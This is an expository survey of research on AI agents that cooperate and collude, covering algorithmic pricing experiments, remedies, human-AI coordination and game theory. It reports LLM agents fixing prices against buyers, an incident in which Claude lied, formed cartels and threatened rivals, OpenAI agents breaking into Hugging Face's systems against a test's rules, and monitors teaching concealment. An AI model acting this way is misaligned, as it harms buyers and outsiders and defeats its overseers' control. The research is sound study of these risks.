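This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which charging 8 counts as cooperating. If the rival follows grim trigger, a seller that cuts its price gains 4 once and loses 4 in every later round. The high price is therefore an equilibrium of the repeated game when δ is at least 1/2, as in the running example.

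The buyers purchase 16 units when both sellers charge 6, and 12 when both charge 8. They pay 2 more for each of those 12 units, or 24 in total. They also lose about 4 on the units they no longer buy, which were worth between 6 and 8 to them. The sellers together gain 8 and the buyers lose 28, so the higher price is a Pareto improvement only if the buyers are not counted.

Sellers find it easier to keep prices high when they are patient, can clearly see each other's past moves and can punish each other, the same conditions that help other agents cooperate. Competition law forbids firms to agree on prices, but sellers who play grim trigger can keep prices high without any agreement. Economists call this tacit collusion, and the law usually does not prohibit it.

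### Programs that learn to keep prices high

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested whether simple learning programs would discover tacit collusion on their own. Two Q-learning programs sold slightly different products that each cost 1 to make. In each round they chose from 15 prices, knowing only the prices of the previous round. They could not communicate and did not know how buyers would respond.

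The simulation used a logit model of demand, a standard formula in which buyers move gradually from one seller to the other as the price difference grows. The share of buyers who choose seller *i* is

exp((2 − *p*ᵢ)/μ) ÷ [exp((2 − *p*₁)/μ) + exp((2 − *p*₂)/μ) + 1],

where exp(*x*) is the number *e* raised to the power *x*, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the prices, and 2 is the quality of both products. The number μ, here 0.25, measures how different the products seem to buyers. The final 1 stands for the option of buying nothing. If both sellers charge the competitive price of about 1.47, some 6 per cent of buyers choose that option. At the monopoly price of about 1.93, which maximises the sellers' joint profit, 27 per cent do.

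Calvano and colleagues measured collusion by the profit gain

Δ = (π − πN) / (πM − πN),

where π is the average profit the programs ended up with, πN the profit under competition and πM the profit under monopoly. Δ is 0 if the sellers compete fully and 1 if they act as one firm. It came out between 0.7 and 0.9 across a wide range of learning settings. In the setting that the researchers examined most closely, it was 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four.

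Pricing programs might charge high prices because they are colluding, or because they have not learned that a lower price would earn more. To distinguish the two, Calvano and colleagues waited until the programs' prices had settled, then forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its price in the next round, and both returned to their old prices over about five to seven rounds. If both had been charging 1.78, for example, the second program dropped to about 1.54 however large the first one's cut had been. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the first program lost more from this response than it had gained from its cut.

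The programs never learned grim trigger. While learning, they sometimes tried prices at random, and under grim trigger any such experiment would have set off a long price war. They also colluded much less when future profits counted for less. Lowering δ from 0.95 to 0.35 reduced the profit gain to 0.16. Programs with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish anyone, earned only slightly more than competitive profits.

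### Is it slow or faulty learning?

Q-learning reaches these prices very slowly. With mid-range settings, the programs needed an average of 850,000 rounds to settle, which would take almost a century if shops changed their prices every hour. In *Artificial Collusion*, Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2026) conclude that Q-learning finds collusive equilibria only on timescales irrelevant to a firm. They also object that the simulations commit competitors to using the same algorithm. Calvano and colleagues had acknowledged that the timescale was an open issue, but noted that prices start to rise long before the programs settle.

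Other economists suspected that the programs were making mistakes. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes found that Q-learning programs could charge high prices even if they had no memory or were set to maximize only the current round's profit. The threat of punishment cannot explain high prices in either case.

In reply, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, traced the mistake to how these programs explored. The programs began with unrealistically high estimates of what every price would earn, and switched prices whenever one earned less than estimated. They could settle on a high price without learning that undercutting earned more. When memoryless programs tried prices at random instead, they almost always ended at about 1.07, the lowest available price above the cost of 1. Patient programs that explored at random and remembered the last round still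 earned more than 80 per cent of the monopoly profit, and they punished price cuts. These findings answer the criticism that the 2020 result came from faulty learning, but they also mean that similar prices in other simulations may be accidental.

The 2023 paper also cites work by Frick in which more advanced learning programs colluded much sooner than Q-learning does, still without supervision.

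But many learning programs do not collude. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) paired seven standard learning methods in every combination, including each with a copy of itself, in a market where the goods were identical and the cheaper seller won every buyer. After ten million rounds, 25 of the 28 pairings ended close to the competitive price. The clearest exception was UCB, which kept prices near the maximum when paired with a copy of itself. PPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, moved towards the competitive price even when the goods differed. We therefore cannot generalize findings about Q-learning to all pricing software.

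### Language models as sellers

Large language models are already trained, so they do not need hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents into the same kind of market for 300 rounds. Each agent could see prices from up to 100 past rounds, along with its own sales and profits, and could write notes to itself. The researchers prompted each agent to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion or retaliation.

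The researchers compared two versions of the prompt in 21 runs each. In one, they warned the agents against actions that would reduce profits. In the other, they encouraged experiments and pointed out that a seller usually sells more by charging less than its competitor. Prices ended above the competitive level with both versions, but the first led to much higher prices and profits close to monopoly levels. When asked, agents given the first prompt also answered that undercutting would increase sales. The difference in wording seems to have changed which considerations affected their pricing.

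Some of the agents' notes warned against starting a price war, which may explain the high prices. To test this, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the simulations and replaced an agent's notes with such a warning. The agent then set substantially higher prices than it had originally. The 2026 revision of the paper reports that the main results also hold for the newer GPT-5.2.

The size of the effect depends on the model. When Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, 76 per cent of runs ended above the competitive price under the first prompt and 29 per cent under the second.

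Whether agents keep prices high also depends on how a company connects the model to its shop. In Bichler and colleagues' experiments, agents that read the full list of past prices and chose a new price every round could keep prices high, even when they sold identical goods. In a cheaper arrangement, the agent read a summary of past results and chose a range of prices, with a probability for each, to use over the next 25 rounds. Two agents set up this way moved towards the competitive price. An inspector who examined only the model and its prompt would miss this difference.

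Anthropic tested larger groups of three to eight sellers, which all paid the same wholesale price of 10 and each tried to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, the agents began to collude almost at once. One argued in the first round that a price war would destroy everyone's margin, and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. Without a private channel, they used a public list to match one another's prices to the penny. Matching is weaker evidence of collusion than an agreed minimum, because identical sellers would also charge identical prices under full competition.

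### Sellers that differ

In most of these experiments, every seller ran the same program. Real competitors may use different models, plan over different periods and have different information. Keppo and colleagues expected such differences to make collusion harder. An impatient seller has more to gain from cutting its price, and a seller that cannot see its rival's past prices cannot reliably detect or threaten to punish a cut. The researchers tested this with agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model.

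| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Two impatient agents | About 0% |
| One patient agent, one impatient | 10% |
| One agent with more price data, one with less | 7% |
| A language-model agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller language model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
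| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most of the differences reduced prices, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model led by setting a high price, and the smaller one followed.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) gives less reason for optimism, because markets that mixed models were not, as a group, significantly less collusive than markets with a single model. Lee tested 11 combinations of inexpensive models from four companies, with four sellers in each market and 20 runs per combination. Only the market with one seller from each company was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. When all four sellers ran the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79 per cent of the possible gain from collusion, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 72 per cent and a DeepSeek model 24 per cent. GPT-5 nano captured none, because its prices drifted above even the monopoly level and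 drove buyers away.

In the mixed markets, Gemini tended to set the high price but earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which charged a few cents less and attracted more buyers. A regulator who blamed the first seller to raise prices might therefore punish one that had profited little.

These two experiments varied different things, so their results are compatible. Together they suggest that buyers cannot rely for protection on sellers choosing different AI companies, and that restricting the data that sellers have about one another may help more. Keppo and colleagues connect their result on price data to the US Justice Department's case against the software company RealPage over information-sharing between competitors. Limiting the information programs have about each other also prevented cooperation in Duclaux and colleagues' work on partial transparency.

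### Bans, penalties and new competitors

The simplest remedy would be to tell agents not to collude. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a written ban on collusion with enforced rules. Pairs of language-model agents decided how much to produce of several goods, and could collude by dividing the market, each leaving some goods to the other. The researchers used six pairings of models and ran each condition 90 times.

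One experiment compared agents that had no rules, agents whose prompt banned collusion, and agents that faced a public list of rules and penalties. A program enforced the list by checking market results for signs of collusion and applying the penalties, and it recorded every decision in a log that nobody could alter. Severe collusion occurred in 50 per cent of runs with no rules and in 5.6 per cent of runs with the enforced rules. The ban alone did not reliably reduce collusion.

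Garra found a similar ranking in price competition. A warning in the prompt lowered prices but did not remove the problem. Under the prompt that had produced the highest prices, deducting the expected damages for collusion brought prices close to the competitive level. Having a new competitor enter at random times had the strongest effect. Instructions can sometimes help, though. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded when told to avoid collusion.

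Like contracts, enforced rules change the payoffs. But enforcement is easier in the simulations than in real markets, because the researchers know the costs and the demand. They can calculate the competitive price exactly and collect every penalty automatically. A competition authority would have to estimate that price and might have to defend its estimate in court.

### Evidence from petrol stations

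The best-known evidence from a real market comes from a study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues. Where two stations competed locally, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software but not when only one had, according to Lee's summary of their 2024 paper. This suggests that competition had weakened. If the software had only helped stations predict demand, a station that adopted it alone should have benefited too.

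The prices do not show how the software produced this result, and field studies of this kind usually cannot identify the mechanism, as Calvano and colleagues observed in 2023. The programs may have learned to punish price cuts or kept prices high for some simpler reason. Pricing software can also harm buyers without collusion. Lee cites work by Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay showing that when some sellers can change prices faster than others, all of them charge higher prices.

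More recent evidence covers more of the economy but does even less to establish the cause. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 study that found markups grew faster at firms that had adopted AI pricing. The share of pricing jobs that involve AI has grown more than tenfold since 2010. None of this evidence isolates the effect of language-model agents, which companies have only recently begun using to set prices.

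### Exclusion and coercion

Price-fixing is an example of a wider problem that Dafoe and colleagues call exclusion. People who become better at cooperating with one another may use this ability against everyone else. Reputation systems on hidden online markets help criminals trade with strangers. Interest groups can work together to take wealth from others without producing any. A country that becomes more united may become more dangerous to its rivals.

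Skills that help agents cooperate can also help them coerce others through threats or force. An agent that understands what another needs also knows what it can threaten to take away, and an agent that can make believable promises can probably make believable threats. Cooperation and coercion are hard to separate because cooperation itself often depends on punishment, as it does under grim trigger or an enforced contract.

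Training for one purpose can produce several of these behaviours at once. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Claude began to lie, form illegal cartels, threaten rivals and refuse refunds after Anthropic trained it to withstand hostile agents. This happened in Vending-Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing businesses. Anthropic attributed the behaviour to that training and to other training specific to business. When Anthropic left both out for Claude Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared.

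Dafoe and colleagues nevertheless propose that large, widely shared improvements in the ability to cooperate will usually do more good than harm. Cooperation benefits those who take part, whereas when everyone gets better at coercion, the gains partly cancel out, just as two chess players who both improve remain evenly matched. They add that large cooperative groups have tended to do better than small predatory ones in biology and history.

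They present this as a hypothesis, and it depends heavily on the condition "widely shared". In the pricing example, the sellers gain 8 while the buyers lose 28. The buyers might resist if they could bargain as a group, but there are usually many more buyers than sellers, and each has less at stake. Giving every buyer a capable agent would help only if those agents could also work together.

### Telling wanted from unwanted cooperation

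Harmful cooperation can look like the useful kind. Fishing fleets that limit their catch and punish any fleet that takes more behave much like sellers that restrict output to keep prices up. The fleets may save the fish stock, but they may also make fish more expensive. Researchers therefore cannot judge whether cooperation should be stopped only from how the agents treat one another. They also have to measure its effects on outsiders, which in a market they can do by comparing prices with the competitive level.

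Sellers may charge a high price without enforcing it. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) presents a test for enforcement based on the forced price cuts in Calvano and colleagues' experiment. The test makes two copies of a running market with the same random numbers, forces one seller to cut its price in one copy, and compares how the other seller behaves in the two. Even without collusion, a seller that cares only about its current profit will lower its own price by 29 to 44 per cent of the other seller's cut. A response counts as enforcement if it is stronger than this and makes the original cut unprofitable.

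Q-learning programs easily passed this threshold, answering a price cut with cuts 1.3 times as large. Of nine language-model agents with no special training in pricing, only one punished price cuts. Several of the others followed crude rules tied to the size of the numbers in the prompt, so their prices looked either more or less collusive when Tran and Yu multiplied all the amounts by ten.

Tran and Yu also trained a very small model against two kinds of rival. Against a rival that played tit for tat, it learned to keep its price high but never to punish. Against a rival that undercut it, it learned in some training runs to match every cut. When each trained model played against a copy of itself, both pairs could earn almost as much as a monopoly, so profits alone could not distinguish them, but only the second pair could defend its prices against a large cut.

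Researchers disagree about how much it matters whether high prices come from agents' mistakes or from agents enforcing them. Keppo and colleagues argue that high prices harm consumers whatever process produces them, so regulators should look at results. Tran and Yu reply, in effect, that the remedy depends on the cause. An owner whose agent overcharges because it misreads the market is losing money and has reason to correct it, while owners whose agents are enforcing a profitable price have no such reason.

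Outside markets, there is often no benchmark like the competitive price for judging whether cooperation is harmful, and the people harmed may include the agents' own principals. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity test coordinated and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was clearly unwanted because the test required the agents to be independent, but developers will not always have set such a clear rule in advance.

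Anderson reports that OpenAI thinks training agents to work under a coordinating agent made them more willing to defer to other agents. But training agents to cooperate less has its own risks. Training them to compete may teach them to exploit others, and rewarding them for individual contributions may lead them to hide work or claim false credit. A monitor that penalises collusion could teach them to conceal it.

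Dafoe and colleagues suggest looking for tools that help agents reach agreements more than they help agents make threats. One candidate is a contract that takes effect only if every party accepts it. But two sellers would both accept a contract to charge 8, so this safeguard protects buyers only if the contract needs their acceptance too.

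## Why study agents dealing with agents, and does it carry over to people?

In most of the experiments described so far, programs dealt with other programs. People will also deal with agents, for instance when a customer haggles with a shop's agent or a driver meets a self-driving car at a junction. Findings about programs may not apply then, because people have habits and expectations that programs lack and may treat a machine differently from another person.

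### Vertical and horizontal coordination

Dafoe and colleagues distinguish vertical from horizontal coordination. Vertical coordination is between a principal and the agent that serves it, such as a shopper and the program that shops for them. The principal's wishes have priority, and the problem is to align the agent's goals with the principal's or, failing that, to keep the agent under control. Horizontal coordination is between several principals whose wishes all count, such as the shopper and the seller.

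Research on alignment and on human-machine interaction deals mainly with vertical problems, those between a person and their agent. If it succeeds, a shopper and their shopping agent have a common interest, which is a special case in the study of cooperation. But the shopper and the seller still disagree about the price, however well aligned their agents are. Dafoe and colleagues therefore make horizontal problems like this one the main focus of cooperative AI. They think alignment researchers have paid too little attention to bargaining, trust, commitment and credible communication.

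A person and a machine can also face a horizontal problem, as when a customer haggles with a shop's agent. The 2020 paper covered people cooperating with one another, people cooperating with machines, and tools such as translation software that help people cooperate. It also predicted that as AI improved, much of the cooperation between people would pass to their agents. For example, drivers who meet on a narrow road now have to settle who goes first, but fully self-driving cars could do this for them.

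### Reasons for studying agents with agents

Dafoe and colleagues take each agent's basic preferences as given and leave to alignment research the question of what those preferences should be. This suits game theory, because calculating an equilibrium requires knowing the payoffs. A researcher can write a program's payoffs into its code or prompt but has to infer a person's. Someone who plays for money may also care about fairness or feel guilty about cheating, in which case their payoffs differ from the amounts of money in the experiment.

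Experiments with programs are also cheaper and easier to repeat. *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) compared 25 programs in games of up to 50,000 rounds, while its three main studies with people covered 472 games in total. The experiment in *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) ran from March to June and paid 234 people an average of £14.89 each. The researchers had to run part of it at a second university after they ran out of available participants at the first. A researcher can also restart a program, change one sentence of its prompt and compare the results, whereas a person remembers the first attempt.

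AI agents also increasingly deal with each other, for example when they trade in markets for their principals. Dafoe and colleagues expected machines to cooperate differently from people, because machines can exchange more information, respond more closely to each other's strategies and develop languages that people find hard to interpret. Experiments on people alone would therefore not show how these agents behave.

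Finally, companies already have commercial reasons to build agents that serve their users well, but the Cooperative AI Foundation argues that they also have financial reasons to build agents that act strategically and resist exploitation. Researchers on mixed motives would have little to do if companies instead made every agent friendly to everyone.

These commercial incentives protect an agent's own user better than they protect the people it deals with. A shop profits when its agent gets good prices, so a customer who bargains with that agent can't rely on the shop's incentives to protect them. Experiments between programs also don't show how the customer will behave.

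### Teamwork with people

Programs trained against one another, without meeting a person, have beaten human experts at Go and StarCraft. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explain why this success may not extend to teamwork. In a game of pure conflict, an agent can plan for its opponent's best reply, and any mistake the opponent makes helps the agent. In one example, the agent expects a payoff of 3 but gets 7 because the person makes a mistake. In a common-interest game, the agent picks the option that would bring 8 with a perfect partner, but both get 1 if the person makes a mistake.

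Carroll and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, then dish it up and serve it, which earns them both 20 points. For each of five kitchens, the researchers recorded about 16 games played by pairs of people and trained two programs to imitate the players, each on a different half of the recordings. A new agent trained with one imitator as its partner, and the other imitator stood in for a person in the tests.

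Agents that had trained with copies of themselves, or with a population of similar agents, scored very well with partners of their own kind but much worse with the imitation person. The agent that had trained with an imitator did much better with the imitation person. Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people, each of whom played with one type of agent in all five kitchens. The agent trained with an imitator scored highest in three kitchens and roughly tied with the best other agent in the remaining two.

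The difference was smaller with real people than in the simulation, probably because people adapted to the agents. In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents that had trained with one another usually expected everyone to move in the same direction, so they kept colliding with people until the people gave way. In another kitchen, these agents used only one of the two pots and waited beside it while their human partner filled the other.

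Training with an imitator did not make agents reliable either. *OvercookedV2* (2025) reports that in the simplest kitchen, a person could disrupt the routines of the agents that Carroll and colleagues had released, including the one trained with an imitator, just by leaving plates on several counters. Some agents then stood in a corner, and others kept picking up the same onion and putting it down again.

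An agent may therefore need more varied practice as much as data about people. Carroll and colleagues thought variety alone was unlikely to explain their results, but suggested training one agent on many different kitchens to test this. Later experiments support the value of variety. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes an agent trained to work with artificial partners that followed different conventions. In tests with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, it was the only one of four agents that led to a higher average score than an expert human partner did.

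*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) describes an agent trained with varied partners in varied kitchens. In a study with 73 participants, it coordinated better with people than agents trained by five earlier methods. Agents trained in a single kitchen failed when tested in 100 unfamiliar ones. Practice with other programs can therefore prepare an agent to work with people, if the programs and situations are varied enough.

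In Overcooked, a common-interest game, the agents failed because they had learned conventions that people did not share. In mixed-motive games, agents also have to earn people's trust and avoid exploitation.

### Programs that can talk

Crandall and colleagues studied repeated games with both common and conflicting interests. The best of their 25 programs, S++, chooses among a set of simpler strategies, including some that punish defection as grim trigger does. It keeps an aspiration level α, the payoff per round that it considers achievable, and rules out strategies that seem unable to reach it. It then follows one of the remaining strategies for *m* rounds. If it earns *R* per round on average, its new aspiration level is

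λᵐα + (1 − λᵐ)*R*,

where λ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how slowly the level changes. An S++ program that has tried to exploit its partner and earned little can therefore lower its aspirations and switch to a fairer strategy.

S++ soon learned to cooperate with a copy of itself. But when it played four games with people, the two sides cooperated in fewer than 30 per cent of rounds. Pairs of people did not cooperate consistently either. Crandall and colleagues suspected that both kinds of pair needed what economists call cheap talk, messages that do not bind the sender or directly affect the payoffs.

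They added a fixed list of messages to the program and called the new version S#. It tells its partner the plan behind its current strategy, and considers the partner's proposals when choosing its next strategy. In the last of the three studies, 66 people played three games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. Cheap talk doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#.

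Two copies of S# cooperated more than two people did, or a person paired with S#. S# usually kept cooperating once cooperation was established, and usually carried out the plans it announced. Many people broke promises or defected after a run of mutual cooperation, which nearly always reduced their own payoffs. Crandall and colleagues estimated that pairs of people could have done almost as well as two copies of S# if they had been as loyal and honest.

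A program developed for games with other programs worked well with people once it could explain its intentions. But the researchers hid whether each partner was a person or a program, and many participants could not tell. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to the program's behaviour, but not how they would treat a partner they knew was a machine.

Akata and colleagues also tested GPT-4 with human partners and found that predicting their next move helped the model coordinate with them, as it had with a simple program.

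### When people know that their partner is a machine

People tend to cooperate less with machines than with other people, which researchers call the machine penalty. It also occurs outside the laboratory. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that drivers are more likely to refuse the right of way to a self-driving car than to another driver. Dafoe and colleagues describe self-driving cars that worked well with one another but had trouble with human drivers, who assert themselves in subtle ways such as inching forward at a junction. Tests with only self-driving cars would have missed both problems.

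Anwar and Georgalos studied whether conversation can overcome the penalty. Each participant played seven repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas and knew whether the partner was GPT-5.2 or another person. In each round, both players earned 30 points if they both cooperated and 17 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the cooperator earned nothing. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.8, well above the minimum of 0.35 needed for grim trigger to sustain cooperation. The table gives the share of rounds in which both sides cooperated.

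| Partner | Conversation | Both cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 45% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before the first round | 81% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 83% |
| Another person | Before every round | 69% |

A single conversation raised the rate at which participants cooperated with GPT-5.2 from 49 to 84 per cent, and further conversations added almost nothing. The model's own first-round cooperation hardly changed, at about 90 per cent or more of games with or without a conversation, so the improvement came from the people. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that one conversation was enough because GPT-5.2 was predictable and rarely defected first, which left little for later conversations to improve.

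Among participants who could talk before every round, those with an AI partner cooperated about 8 percentage points more than those with a human partner, although the difference was no longer statistically clear in the last three games. Anwar and Georgalos found no machine penalty when people could talk. The experiment cannot show whether there would be one without conversation, because it included no human pairs who could not talk.

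People also seemed to use different strategies with the AI than with other people. Tit for tat fitted the play of about 40 per cent of participants with a human partner, but none with GPT-5.2. Unconditional cooperation fitted 15 per cent with a human partner and 40 per cent with GPT-5.2. These estimates are uncertain because the AI defected so rarely that people had few chances to show whether they would retaliate. When it did defect, participants carried out their threats of punishment only about half the time.

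Wang and colleagues found that conversation alone was not enough for cooperation when people met a new partner in every round. In their experiment, 1,152 students in China played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with other students or GPT-4 agents, exchanging messages before each decision. The researchers told some agents to be selfish, some to be cooperative, and some to be fair, which meant balancing their own interest against the common interest while slightly favouring their own.

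All three types of agent and their student partners often agreed to cooperate, but only the fair agents got as much cooperation from students as other students did. Students who faced a selfish agent had little reason to cooperate. Many who faced a cooperative agent took advantage of it, even though they rated such agents as more trustworthy than people. Students also broke their promises more often with every type of agent than with other students. In this game, breaking a promise to one partner did not affect dealings with the next. Anwar and Georgalos's participants had to face the same partner again, and almost always kept their promises to cooperate.

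The fair agents occasionally broke promises too, and people cooperated most with agents that did so now and then. Wang and colleagues found a correlation, and the agents' personas differed in other ways, so the result doesn't mean that developers should build agents that lie. The students may have responded to signs that an agent would not accept being exploited. GPT-5.2's play in the other experiment also mostly fitted tit for tat, so it was friendly but would retaliate.

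How people treat an agent also depends on who benefits from its success. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) reviewed more than 160 studies and found that researchers handled machines' payoffs in very different ways. In the paper's online experiment with 1,198 people, participants reciprocated much more when they knew that a person would receive the machine's payoff than when they knew nobody would. Deployed agents usually act for someone, so an experiment in which no person receives the agent's earnings may exaggerate the machine penalty, at least for agents whose principals are easy to identify.

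### Language models as substitutes for people

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some social scientists use language models as substitutes for human participants. To draw conclusions about people from the results, they need evidence that the models behave as people do in the respects that matter. Research on the models themselves doesn't need this evidence, because finding that a model defects in a given game can be useful to anyone deploying it, even if people would cooperate.

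*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people by repeating, with LLM agents, an earlier experiment in which hundreds of people played a Prisoner's Dilemma on a network. Each player chose one action per round for all its neighbours. A cooperator earned 7 from each neighbour who cooperated, a defector earned 10, and neither earned anything from a neighbour who defected. The researchers kept the same payoffs and networks but called the actions "green" and "brown" to make the models less likely to recognise the game.

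The researchers tested nine open models, which cooperated at very different rates. Llama 4 came closest to the human average, and they used it for the rest of the study. As among people, cooperation fell in the early rounds and then levelled off. It also reached similar levels on a regular grid, where everyone had four neighbours, and on an uneven network, where players had between two and sixteen. In some conditions, the researchers reshuffled the neighbours after every round.

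The table shows how often individual players cooperated. The spread is the standard deviation, which measures how far individuals typically were from the average.

| Network | People: average | People: spread | Llama 4: average | Llama 4: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 36.8% | 17.0 | 29.1% | 6.9 |
| Uneven | 40.5% | 15.8 | 31.4% | 14.8 |
| Grid, reshuffled | 29.2% | 20.9 | 23.8% | 4.7 |
| Uneven, reshuffled | 32.2% | 20.9 | 36.1% | 8.9 |

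The averages for people and simulated players differ by 4 to 9 percentage points, although the researchers had picked the model that fitted the human data best. The two groups differ more in how much individuals vary. Some people cooperated most of the time and others hardly ever, while in three of the four conditions the simulated players behaved much more alike.

The model also followed different rules from people, whose decisions depended on how many neighbours had just cooperated and on whether they themselves had. On the grid, the model's probability of cooperating again after cooperating differed from people's by an average of 39 percentage points. After defecting, it responded to its neighbours' cooperation in the opposite way from people. Replacing a fifth of the simulated players with ones that chose at random brought some results closer to the human data but did not correct these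 differences.

Other comparisons also found differences. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) tested five small open models over 100 rounds, and none matched the human rate of cooperation. *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents* reports that GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time on networks, whether or not the benefit-to-cost ratio exceeded the number of neighbours. Under Nowak's rule for networks, whether the ratio exceeds that number should make a large difference.

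More encouragingly, *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) found that suitably calibrated models reproduced average human behaviour in several games without being told to imitate particular kinds of people. The study also used the models to predict behaviour in games outside the original human experiments, and registered the predictions in advance so that others could test them. These findings are compatible with Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues' results, since a model can roughly match average behaviour without matching how individuals behave.

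A calibrated model may give a useful estimate of average cooperation under conditions close to those in which researchers have already compared it with people. It is much less reliable for predicting the effect of a new fine or reputation system, because such rules work by changing how individuals respond to one another. Anwar and Georgalos cite an experiment by Kasberger and colleagues in which two GPT-3.5 agents cooperated often, but hardly changed their behaviour when the probability that the game would continue or the reward for cooperation changed. A researcher relying on these agents would have concluded that longer relationships have little effect on cooperation, although they have a large effect among people.

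A lack of variety in the simulated population could be just as misleading. A few persistent defectors can destroy cooperation in a group whose other members retaliate. If the simulation has no such defectors, a set of rules may look safe there but fail when real people use it.

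## How well does game theory describe AI agents?

A language model can match people's average behaviour without following the rules that people follow, and it may be just as far from game theory's rational players. How much that matters depends on what researchers want the theory to do. In *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006) complained that researchers on learning in games seldom made their aims clear, and identified five different ones.

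| Aim | What researchers want | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | A way to calculate properties of a game, such as its equilibria | A correct answer |
| Descriptive | A model of how people, animals or organisations learn | Agreement with observed behaviour |
| Normative | Learning rules that are in equilibrium with one another | No agent gains by switching to another rule |
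| Prescriptive, cooperative | Learning rules for a team of programs with one goal | A high payoff for the team |
| Prescriptive, non-cooperative | A learning rule for one agent among others with their own goals | A high payoff for that agent |

A theory that is useful for one purpose may be unsuitable for another. In fictitious play, an early model of learning, each player counts how often its opponent has made each move and picks the best reply to those frequencies. In two-player zero-sum games, the frequencies approach a Nash equilibrium, which makes the procedure useful for computing one but isn't evidence that people learn this way.

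Playing an equilibrium strategy can also be a poor choice. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for each player to choose each move with probability one third. A player who does this breaks even on average against anybody, including opponents who are easy to beat. Shoham and colleagues point out that equilibrium players never win rock-paper-scissors tournaments. The winner of a 495-person contest in Toronto in 2005 attributed his win to reading his competitors' minds.

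Some researchers judge a learning rule by its regret, the extra payoff an agent would have earned by playing one fixed action throughout, assuming that its partner's moves stayed the same. Suppose an agent cooperates with tit for tat for 100 rounds of the running example and earns 200. Constant defection would have earned 300 against the same 100 cooperative moves, so the agent's regret is 1 per round. An agent that must avoid regret therefore has to defect. But tit for tat would have retaliated, and a constant defector would have earned only 102. Shoham and colleagues object that this standard does not account for an agent's ability to teach its partner. They prefer a rule that does nearly as well as possible against a chosen class of opponents, does well against copies of itself, and earns at least roughly the payoff it can guarantee itself against everyone else.

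Not everyone accepted the five aims. In *An economist's perspective on multi-agent learning*, Fudenberg and Levine (2007) thought only some of them mattered to economics. In *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, Stone (2007) replied that multi-agent learning covers more than game theory can usefully describe.

Developers of AI agents want to predict what other agents will do and to design agents that do well among them. When they use game theory for this, they usually assume that agents have stable preferences and all reach the same equilibrium.

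### Do models have stable preferences?

Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same positive number changes no best reply and no equilibrium, because it only changes the units, like quoting prices in pence instead of pounds. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this rescaling changes what language models do. Pairs of copies of the same model played 10,000 ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas, presented as a criminal interrogation. The penalties ranged from 0.01 to 1,000 times their original size. The table shows each model's lowest and highest cooperation rates across the ten scales.

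| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated when they were larger. The five models' cooperation rates rose and fell at different scales, so the average moved by only 15 percentage points and hid much of the effect.

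Theory predicts no change only if an agent cares about nothing but the penalties. An agent that also places a fixed value on loyalty to its accomplice, for example, should defect least when the penalties are smallest, but that is where Grok defected most.

The prompts also described each agent as either cooperative or selfish. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish. At larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when called cooperative, but Qwen and Grok still cooperated more when called selfish. The experiment does not explain why the selfish label increased cooperation.

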